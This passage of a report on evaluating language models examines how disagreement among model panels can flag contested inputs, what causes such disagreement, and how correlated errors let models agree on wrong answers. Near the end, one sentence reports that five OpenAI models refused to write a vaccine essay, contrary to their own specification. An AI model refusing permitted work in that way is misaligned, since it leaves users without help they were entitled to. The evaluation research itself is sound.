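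A precision figure from one pool therefore can't be applied to another. The coders disagreed on 28% of the texts in the 14 tasks, and Zhang and colleagues designed every request to create a conflict of values. Ordinary messages to a chatbot probably include far fewer contested inputs, though none of these studies measured how many.

To estimate how many inputs are contested, an evaluator could adapt a method that Nakamura and colleagues propose for ambiguous texts. The number of inputs the panel flags is the first estimate, and reviewers correct it by checking a random sample of the pool. In the 2% row, the panel flags 1,590 of the 10,000 inputs. If reviewers check 1,000 at random, they can expect to find 159 flagged inputs and 20 contested ones, so the panel overcounts by 139 in the sample. Scaled up to the whole pool, the overcount is 1,390, and subtracting it from 1,590 gives the correct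 total of 200.

With a target this rare, though, the flags make the estimate less precise. Its standard error is about 110, because nearly all the flags are wrong and the correction has to remove them. Ignoring the flags and multiplying the 20 contested inputs by ten also gives 200, but with a standard error of only about 42.

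## Sorting disagreements by cause

Evaluators can use a disagreement score to choose which inputs to read, but not to determine why the models disagree. Several researchers have examined such inputs one by one and recorded the cause of each disagreement. Others have compared how much answers vary between models with how much one model's answers vary when the question is repeated or reworded.

### Eighty-six build files

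In *Doc2CI*, Ghaleb (2026) had 16 models write configuration files for services that automatically build and test software. The requests came from the services' official documentation, and a program scored how similar each answer was to the documentation's own example, where 1 is identical in meaning. The scores were far apart for 852 requests, with at least one answer scoring 0.72 or more and at least one scoring 0.35 or less. Reviewers examined a random 86 of these requests by hand.

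| Main reason for the gap | Cases |
|---|---|
| One model wrote a fragment, another a complete file | 51 |
| A model's output was broken | 18 |
| The example was not a build configuration at all | 15 |
| Both answers were valid but took different forms | 1 |
| The request allowed several correct answers | 1 |

In one of the 51 cases, the documentation's example was a single line about permissions. GPT-4o wrote that line and scored close to 1. Two other models put the same permission inside a full working file and scored close to 0.

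The prompt called for a "minimal and single valid" configuration. A single line is minimal, but such a fragment often can't run by itself, so the instruction had two reasonable readings. On one of the four services, GPT-4o wrote fragments 80% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 2% of the time, although both come from OpenAI. Most of the 51 cases therefore seem to result from an unclear instruction, and one more sentence in the prompt might have prevented them.

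Ghaleb's method of selecting cases partly explains the low count of valid alternatives. If two models write different, equally good files and neither resembles the example, both score low and the request never enters the sample. The models are also old, and a single weak family, CodeLlama, produced much of the broken output. Even so, build files involve almost no conflicts of value, so the study shows how much models can disagree without such conflicts.

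### Faulty questions and faulty graders

Benchmark auditors use the same kind of flag to look for bad questions. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues gave questions from fifteen popular benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They expected the models to agree on a different answer when the answer key was wrong, and to disagree when the question was badly written.

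Of the 3,062 questions in the fourteen benchmarks without pictures, Vendrow and colleagues removed 310 as badly written and corrected the answer key for 26. Unclear or contradictory wording was about twelve times as common as a wrong key. One question described ten stalls with twenty cows in each, then divided new cows among "the twenty stalls". These counts are minimums, because the method misses any flawed question on which every model's answer matches the key.

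Models' agreement on an answer that differs from the key is weaker evidence of a wrong key than Vendrow and colleagues' expectation implies. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), three models that read images all chose the same option, and it differed from the key, on 117 of 1,500 questions. On another 17, two of the models did so and the third gave no usable answer. But when two of these models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with the 26–27% expected if their errors were unrelated. The audit therefore uses unanimity only to decide which questions people should read first. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) similarly screens medical exam questions by flagging those that all twelve models miss and at least eight answer identically.

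Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists sort apparent failures into three groups: the model's answer was wrong, the grader had rejected a correct answer, or the question or its official answer was defective. Across three benchmarks, they examined 152 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. The model's answer was wrong in only four. In one of the other cases, the grader rejected a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the official answer was written as √6P/18, which is equal.

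Corrected scores from such an audit require careful interpretation. On the physics questions of the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. If the model had failed all 86 of the missing questions, removing them would by itself have raised the score to about 82%. Because the physicists looked only at failures, a defective question that the model had "passed" would have stayed in. The evidence from another benchmark is stronger because the physicists kept 49 of its 50 questions, 29 of them after repairs. The score on that benchmark rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

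An audit can reduce this bias by also checking questions that no model fails. For *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, experts reviewed the 20 questions that the fewest of 21 models answered correctly and 20 that all of them answered correctly. The experts removed two questions and sent 19 back for revision. Only 20 of the reviewed questions came from the low-scoring group, so at least one of these 21 faulty questions was one that every model had answered correctly.

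All these benchmarks are designed to have one right answer per question, so the audits don't measure how often values conflict. The audits show that an evaluator should check the answer key and the grader before attributing a disagreement to the models.

### Public comments, reworded and recategorised

*When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied a task with no official answer. US agencies must consider public comments on proposed rules, and some now use language models to sort them. Najera and colleagues gave four models 1,260 comments on a rule about the foods that shops must stock to accept food-aid benefits. The models recorded whether each comment supported the rule, and summed up its main argument in one or two words.

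The researchers wrote five versions of the prompt to test how much its wording mattered. They compared the resulting lists of arguments by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of labels two lists share divided by the number of distinct labels across both. The average similarity was 0.13 for one model under two prompts and 0.03 for two different models. At those averages, two lists of 200 labels would share about 46 labels in the first case and 12 in the second. Changing the model therefore made a bigger difference than rewording the prompt.

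Both figures are very low because the measure compares exact wording, so "small store burden" and "small business impact" count as different. Najera and colleagues then grouped the labels into themes by meaning and took the theme each model chose most often for each comment. Even then, all four models agreed on only 1.4% of comments. They chose three or four different themes for 78.3% of comments, which the researchers call deep disagreement.

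The models disagreed about whether a comment supported or opposed the policy on only 6.3% of comments. Most of the disagreement arose because each model had to name a single argument. One convenience-store worker wrote that the shop already stocked healthy food, that other customers wanted other things, and that fresh food would spoil. One model chose the burden on small stores and another chose wasted stock. Both arguments are in the comment, and allowing the models to name both would have removed the conflict.

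Najera and colleagues tried a different remedy, a list of 17 categories that nutrition experts had drawn up for the same comments.

| Models' verdicts on a comment | Own labels | Experts' categories |
|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Two themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Three or four themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Conflict over support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The researchers conclude that the list suppressed the deep disagreement without resolving it. A comment can make three different arguments even when every model puts it under "economic impact". The models also chose the same category as the researchers for only 41–70% of a sample of 150 comments. But a short list always merges some themes, and merging near-synonyms does no harm. The study doesn't measure how much of the drop in disagreement came from harmless merging and how much from lost arguments.

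Clearer instructions also raised agreement in the codebook experiment with political scientists. A disagreement score can't show whether agreement rises because people understand the task better or because the form no longer lets them record what they saw.

### The dispute over confident contradiction

Rhodes (2026) argues in *Not Self-Decidable* that the way models disagree reveals the cause. He asked four models whether a simple program could check each condition in a set of rules, or whether it required judgment. For example, a program can check "logs are retained for twenty-four months", but "the disclosure is adequate" requires judgment. The models agreed almost perfectly on obvious cases, with a kappa of 0.92–0.99. On 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and US financial guidance, kappa fell to 0.20–0.50. GPT-4o classified 41 of these conditions as checkable by a program, while Llama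 3.1 classified 145 that way.

Rhodes calls the disagreement "a bug, not humility" and concludes that the models are unreliable, because they gave firm and opposite answers. He considers the objection that these conditions are simply unclear, but argues that in that case all the models should be unsure and none should lean consistently in one direction.

One objection is that models trained to different priorities would also contradict each other firmly. If one company trains its model to avoid automating anything doubtful and another trains its model to save labour, the two models will firmly disagree about what to automate. Rhodes's figures partly fit this explanation. Of the 41 conditions that GPT-4o classified as checkable, Llama classified 39 the same way, compared with about 26 expected if their choices were unrelated. The two models seem to rank the conditions similarly but apply different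 standards. However, GPT-4o was more lenient than Llama on the rules for a bank's credit agent, so GPT-4o doesn't apply one fixed standard to everything.

The firmness of the models' answers is poor evidence for either side, because Rhodes told the models not to hedge and recorded a single label from each. A model that was 51% confident would have given the same answer as one that was 99% confident. The mutual-information score avoids this problem by using probabilities.

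*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) gives another reason to doubt that unclear questions make all models unsure. The answer to "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. If one model has learned only the first answer and another only the second, they will confidently contradict each other because the question doesn't give the film's date. The paper therefore separates "world ambiguity", all the answers a question allows, from "model ambiguity", the answers a given model has learned. In the paper's tests, even the strongest model had learned far fewer valid answers than the questions allowed.

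Rewording the question is a better test. A model with a settled priority should give the same answer when only the wording changes, while an unreliable model may switch. Rhodes ran this test with paraphrases written by another model and with fixed templates that put neutral wording around the original. The table shows how often each model contradicted itself, first on conditions that divided the panel and then on conditions that didn't.

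| Model | Templates: divided / undivided | Paraphrases: divided / undivided |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 33% / 5% | 28% / 6% |
| GPT-4o | 44% / 7% | 15% / 8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 13% / 10% | 25% / 8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 20% / 27% | 16% / 10% |

The result partly supports both sides. Opus and GPT-4o were much less stable on the conditions that divided the panel, so some of their disagreement with other models was unreliable. But under the templates, Opus kept its answers on 67% of those conditions and GPT-4o on 56%, and Llama was no less stable on those conditions than on the others. Rhodes calls the instability secondary evidence and concedes that some conditions are "genuinely grey".

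Repeating the question would have missed the instability. When Rhodes reran the same prompts on three of the models months later, they reproduced 97–99% of their labels. He used deterministic decoding, which makes repeated answers look stable regardless of the model's confidence.

A model that gives the same answer in every wording isn't necessarily acting on a value. A model that incorrectly treats 2100 as a leap year will miscount the days in every wording, and a model with information about only one *Jungle Book* film will name the same actor every time. Rewording shows which answers are consistent, but the evaluator must still find out why.

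Rhodes also tried clarifying the task with a decision procedure and worked examples. On the AI Act, the share of conditions that divided the panel fell from 65% to 34%. Across both sets of regulations, 71 disputed conditions became unanimous, but the new consensus was right on only 57.7% of them, while always answering "checkable" would have been right on 74.6%. With a second, equally correct set of examples, the new consensus was right on 75.9%. The accuracy figures are uncertain because the reference labels came from a language model. Still, their dependence on the choice of examples suggests that agreement after a clarification does not prove the rule is now right.

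### Rewordings that change the question

The test works only if the rewording keeps the meaning the same. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detect Before You Disambiguate* that a model has to interpret an unclear question before paraphrasing it. Given "When did the team win the championship?", it may write a version that names a team. The answers then look stable because the paraphrase has removed the ambiguity. This might partly explain why GPT-4o changed its answers less often under Rhodes's paraphrases than under his templates, though he attributes the difference to GPT-4o nearly always answering "judgment".

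Chen and colleagues instead make small mechanical changes to each question. A program swaps a word for a common synonym, turns "who's" into "who is", replaces "when" with "at what time", or adds an opening such as "Hey so". It then collects five answers to the original question and one to each variant and measures how far the answers differ in meaning.

The method's score is how often it gives a question with several readings a higher value than a clear one, where 50% is chance. Its two versions averaged 61–64% across four datasets and three families of small models. Simpler methods, such as asking the model directly whether a question was unclear, averaged 49–59%. The version that needs no access to a model's internals reached 75–79% on one set of questions about pictures, but on one set of text questions it was close to chance for two of the three models. An evaluator can therefore use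 small rewordings to help rank inputs for review, but not to certify that a question is clear.

Tang and colleagues offer a way to find the separate readings of a question. The evaluator asks a model for every plausible answer, has it write a more specific question for each answer, and asks it each of those questions several times. An answer counts if the model keeps giving it. Running this on every model in a panel could show whether two of them are answering different questions.

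### One request, sorted step by step

These methods can be combined into a procedure. Take an invented request:

> My late aunt left a note asking me to burn her letters unread. My cousin is writing a family history and wants them. What should I do?

Six models answer, and a grader places each answer on a scale from 0 (burn them all) to 10 (give them all to the cousin). The procedure then has five steps:

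1. **Repeat.** Ask each model the same question several times and average the scores. This removes chance in the choice of words.
2. **Reword.** Do the same with harmless rewordings, preferably mechanical ones that a person has checked. This removes sensitivity to phrasing.
3. **Check the facts and the scoring.** Correct false claims, filters that blocked an answer and grading errors.
4. **Clarify.** Find out whether the models read the request or the scale differently, add the missing detail and ask again.
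5. **Ask people.** Put the clarified request to a varied panel.

For the first two steps, the evaluator gives each model five wordings, drawn at random from a longer list, and asks each wording four times. That makes 20 answers per model and 120 in total. The models' averages are 1, 1, 3, 7, 9 and 9, and the variance of these six numbers is 14.4. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, here dividing by five instead of six because the mean comes from the same numbers.)

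Some of the 14.4 is left over from chance and phrasing, because 20 answers don't average them out completely. To estimate that part, the evaluator takes each model's average for each wording and calculates how much these five averages vary within the model. Suppose this variance is 4.0 for a typical model. A mean of five such averages then has a variance of 4.0/5 = 0.8, and the variance between the models is

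14.4 − 0.8 = 13.6

If none of the models had a settled preference, the result would be close to zero.

The evaluator can use the same data to estimate the variance with only one answer per model. Suppose answers to an identical wording have a variance of 2.0. Averaging four of them reduces that to 0.5, so the remaining 3.5 of the 4.0 comes from the wording. A panel with one answer per model, each to a randomly drawn wording, would have had an average variance of 13.6 + 3.5 + 2.0 = 19.1. More than a quarter of that comes from differences in wording and variation between answers to the same wording.

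In the third step, the evaluator reads the answers. Model A's answers describe the note as legally binding, which is false where this user lives. When the evaluator adds the correct fact to the request and asks again, A's average rises from 1 to 3. The grader had read only the first paragraph of each of model F's answers and missed the later advice to hold back anything private. Scored in full, the answers average 7 instead of 9. Several graders would help catch such errors, but graders can also disagree about a bad answer. In *Evaluation of Small Language Models for Arabic Language Processing* (Alsubhi, Alhusayni and colleagues, 2026), the three judges disagreed more often about the output of weaker models.

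The fourth step shows that models B and E made different assumptions. B assumed the user had promised to burn the letters, and E assumed the aunt hadn't known about the family history. The user would know the truth, so the evaluator adds that there was no promise and that the aunt did know. B's average rises to 3 and E's falls to 7.

| After this step | A | B | C | D | E | F | Variance between models |
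|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating and rewording | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 13.6 |
| Checking facts and scoring | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 8.8 |
| Clarifying the request | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4.0 |

The last column assumes that the variation within each model stays the same, so each figure is the variance of the six averages minus 0.8. The remaining variance is 4.0, about a fifth of the 19.1 that single answers would have shown. Real cases will be less tidy, and correcting a mistake can even increase the variance if the mistake happened to bring one model closer to the others.

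Three models now lean towards burning the letters and three towards handing them over, and no one has found an error in their reasons. The split could still be a quirk of the models, so the evaluator asks 60 people of different ages, backgrounds and beliefs. Each person first answers a few questions to show that they understand the situation, then gives their advice and explains it. They answer a reworded version a week later, because people's answers vary too. In Najera and colleagues' study, the only human annotator changed 21 of 40 labels after seeing the models' suggestions.

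Suppose eight people switch sides and the other 52 divide 28 to 24. If the 28 mostly mention the aunt's right to privacy and the 24 mostly mention what the letters could mean to the living, the request is contested. If 50 of the 52 gave the same advice, the request would probably not be contested, and three of the models would have a stable habit that few people share. The evaluator should also ask these people whether the opposite advice would be acceptable. If they split evenly but would be content with either answer, the disagreement is a matter of taste or near-indifference.

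Some uncertainty remains after all five steps. A model may lean towards burning the letters because its developer wrote a strict privacy rule. The human panel can't reveal that, but comparing the answers with the developer's model specification might. The readers may have missed a factual error or an unstated assumption. Sixty people from one country may also agree on something that divides people elsewhere.

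This one request took 360 model answers over three rounds and 120 human answers, so an evaluator could apply the procedure only to a shortlist. Starting with the repeats and rewordings saves the most work, because a program can run them and drop every input on which the variance between models falls to about zero.

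## What is missed when all the models agree

Dropping every input on which the models agree saves work, but it also drops inputs on which they all give the same wrong or objectionable answer. Disagreement scores cannot detect these shared errors. The dropped inputs may also include some that divide people but that the models all answer alike. How much an evaluator loses this way depends on how often models fail together, a question software engineers studied long before chatbots.

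### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers in the 1980s hoped to make critical software safer by having several people write the same program separately and combining the programs' outputs by vote. The expected benefit depended on the programs failing independently. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

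Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from one specification, which the researchers had corrected after an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th, thoroughly tested program.

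Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. One program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from California also failed on all of them.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson suggest that different people make the same mistakes in the harder parts of a problem. They don't blame the specification. They also point out that two earlier experiments couldn't have found such faults, because the experimenters assumed that an output was correct whenever two programs agreed.

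The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of the voting method disputed it, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of inaccurate statements about the work. No more than eight programs ever failed at once, so comparing all 27 would have exposed every failure, but a panel of two or three could have missed some.

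### Why language models make the same mistakes

Language models probably have more in common than the students' programs did. Developers train them on much of the same public text, so a mistake repeated on thousands of web pages can end up in every model. Developers then adjust the models using people's feedback, and if raters at two companies both reward a cheerful tone, both companies' models may learn to be cheerful with someone who has just lost a parent. Some training text also comes from other models, which can pass on their errors. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) lists shared data and text from other models as possible reasons why models answer alike, but tests neither.

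In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used existing answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected if wrong choices were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

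Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more wrong answers. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

The random baseline is too low, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. Faulty answer keys could also explain part of why more accurate models agree more often when both are marked wrong. Suppose the key is wrong for 2% of four-option questions, every model gives the true answer to those, and models choose among the wrong options at random on the other questions they miss. Two weak models that are both marked wrong on 40% of questions will give the same answer on 37% of those. Two strong models that are both marked wrong on only 5% will give the same answer on 60% of those, although their real mistakes are no more alike.

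Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, dealt with a different problem, which is that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Their similarity score uses the same formula as kappa, but with a chance agreement that depends on the models' accuracies. For two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ on questions with k options, chance agreement is

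a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

Two models with 80% accuracy on four-option questions would agree on 65.3% of them by chance, and two with 60% accuracy would agree on 41.3%. If the first pair agrees on 85% of the questions and the second on 75%, both pairs have a similarity of about 0.57. The full measure uses each model's probabilities for the options instead of a single choice.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. Similarity increased with accuracy on both benchmarks, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. That difference is consistent with similar feedback making models alike, but Goel and colleagues call their analysis of the causes preliminary. Faulty answer keys are a weaker objection here, because the models still made many real mistakes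 on these benchmarks.

All these models are now old, but the more recent *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, discussed earlier, found a similar tendency in models that read images.

### Similar answers to open questions

Models can also give similar answers to requests that have no wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times, and compared the answers' embeddings. The average similarity between pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while unrelated answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river.

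Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated answers are a poor baseline because any two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a length. They instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest average similarities between two different models. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the unrelated answers as only a reference point for the scale.

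Some similarity remains after this correction. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20–32% of the answers with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of the original tests. But that test compared repeated answers from a single model, so it provides little evidence about panels.

Counting ideas gives a clearer result. In 750 new answers from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% compared time to a river. The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and nobody knows whether people would use it less often than the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three requests, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

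### When people differ and the models don't

A large survey shows that people's preferences can vary widely where models' answers vary little. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one that tested OpenAI's specification) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of several everyday requests, participants chose the answer they preferred from four. Three answers represented the two ends and the middle of a scale of values, such as religious tradition versus secular reason, or security versus self-expression. For instance, if someone was "struggling with a loss", one reply might affirm the person's faith and another offer secular comfort. The fourth was an ordinary answer from a Llama model.

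The researchers also had 21 models answer the requests freely, and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the same scales. People's scores varied widely within every country. Almost all of the models' English answers were secular and favoured self-expression, and their range covered only 41% of people's scores. An evaluator who compared the models on these scales would have found little disagreement.

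The true gap may be smaller, because the main analysis left out every case where a participant chose the ordinary Llama answer. Preferring one answer also doesn't make a request contested, since someone who would like a religious reply to news of a death may still find a secular one acceptable.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared moral verdicts from people and models on 500 short cases selected from ETHICS, an existing set of moral questions. Three people judged each case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority human verdict on 88–89% of the cases. On average, a pair of models agreed 91.2% of the time, compared with 88.1% for a pair of people.

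These figures allow an estimate of how many of the cases that divide people a panel of the three models would miss. When three judges split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so the share of split cases is the pairwise disagreement rate divided by 2/3. If every case had three valid verdicts from people and three from models, the people split on about 0.119 ÷ (2/3) = 18% of the cases, or 89, and the models split on 13%, or 66. Even if the people also split on all 66 of those, the models would have been unanimous on at least 23 of the 89 cases that divided people, so the panel would miss at least a quarter of them.

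The number is probably higher, since the two sets of cases are unlikely to overlap completely. The three judges for each case came from a pool of only five people with a broadly Central European background, and a more varied group might have disagreed on more cases. However, some of the disagreements may be mistakes or different readings of a short text.

The three models can also all give the opposite verdict to the one people unanimously give. In one case, a seller claims to deserve good publicity from a customer who bought a nice truck from him. All three people found this reasonable, and all three leading models rejected it, so the disagreement score is zero. Machidon and colleagues suggest that people saw a recommendation as a fair return for good service, while the models required a more formal entitlement.

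People and models can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. In another case, a driver who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth gives the excuse, "No because I stole this car." All three people and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Across all the cases about duties and excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while the leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57%).

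Comparing the models' reasons with one another wouldn't have exposed the difference in the toll-booth case, because all the models gave the same reason. A model's stated reason also may not be what produced its verdict.

### The price of a more varied panel

One remedy is to add models that differ more from the rest, though choosing models from different companies helps only a little. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of the Hugging Face data, two models from the same company shared wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often, and two with the same basic design about 8 points more often. Models from different companies with different designs still chose the same wrong option about 40% of the time.

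Less accurate models share fewer mistakes with the most accurate ones, but make more of their own. Machidon and colleagues' panel included two GaMS models, which specialise in Slovene and were more willing to accept the truck seller's claim. Adding them to a panel could have flagged that case. But Gemma 12B, another small model in the study, matched the human majority on only 50.5% of the questions about overall welfare, while Claude matched it on 91.9%. Claude therefore matched the majority where Gemma did not on at least 41% of these questions, and adding Gemma to a panel with Claude would have created a disagreement on each of them.

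Suppose the models in a strong panel all give the same wrong answer to 200 of 10,000 inputs and the right answer to the rest. A new member gives a different answer to half of the 200, but also gets 20% of the other 9,800 wrong. It exposes 100 shared errors and adds 1,960 false alarms, so reviewers have to read about 21 disagreements for every shared error they find.

An evaluator can also get more variety from a single model. Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked each model for four answers at once "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one answer that favoured security rose from 30% to 53%. Answers from one model prompted this way were better for learning people's preferences than ordinary answers from 21 models.

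This method can show which answers the panel left out, but a model told to give diverse answers may also write opposing answers to a question that nobody disputes. People would still have to judge whether the alternatives are reasonable. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar limit when they asked for unexpected metaphors. The most common idea became less dominant, but the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise, and many more answers were impossible to classify.

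### Auditing the agreed inputs

The most direct remedy is to have people check a random sample of the inputs on which the models agree. Suppose the panel agrees on 900,000 of a million inputs, and reviewers check 300 of those without finding a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest rate that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is

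p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If an audit of the agreed inputs finds no failures, the result is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of about 1%, or up to 9,000 failures. If reviewers had confirmed 5,000 failures among the 100,000 inputs on which the models disagreed, the agreed inputs could still contain nearly twice as many.

The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of inputs checked, so lowering it gets expensive:

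| Agreed inputs checked, no failures found | Highest rate still possible | Failures possible in 900,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2,700 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 900 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 90 |

Such an audit is infeasible for very rare failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing can't show that life-critical software meets the extremely low failure rates it needs, or that separately written programs fail independently at those rates.

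Reviewers can check more inputs from topics where they expect shared errors, such as religion or bereavement, and weight the results as in active testing. They should still draw some inputs from every other topic. An evaluator might not have predicted that all five OpenAI models would violate their own specification by refusing to write the vaccine essay.

Using another model as the reviewer would be cheaper, but it may miss the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts any wrong answer it would also have given. In Goel and colleagues' tests, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored ten percentage points higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

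Finding contested inputs requires several human reviewers per input. If 30% of people would dissent on an input, three reviewers will still all agree 37% of the time, and the audit will miss it. So even if an audit of 300 inputs finds no contested ones, up to about 1.6% of the inputs the models agree on, or roughly 14,000, could be contested in this way. Ten reviewers would all agree only 3% of the time, but the audit would take 3,000 judgments instead of 900.

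Someone must then work out why the reviewers split. Oesterling and colleagues warn that unclear rules can be hard to tell apart from conflicting values, because clarifying a rule may require choosing between values. A rule that tells a model to encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood" is vague, but any more precise version would favour some people's idea of equality over others'.

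An evaluator could also start from requests already known to divide people and count how often the panel agrees on them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues have published a dataset that could help, with more than 2,500 requests, each with a set of answers that at least ten people have judged. The count would estimate the share of divisive requests that the panel misses, at least among requests like these. But the participants recorded which answer they preferred, so the evaluator would still have to find out whether they considered the other answers unacceptable.
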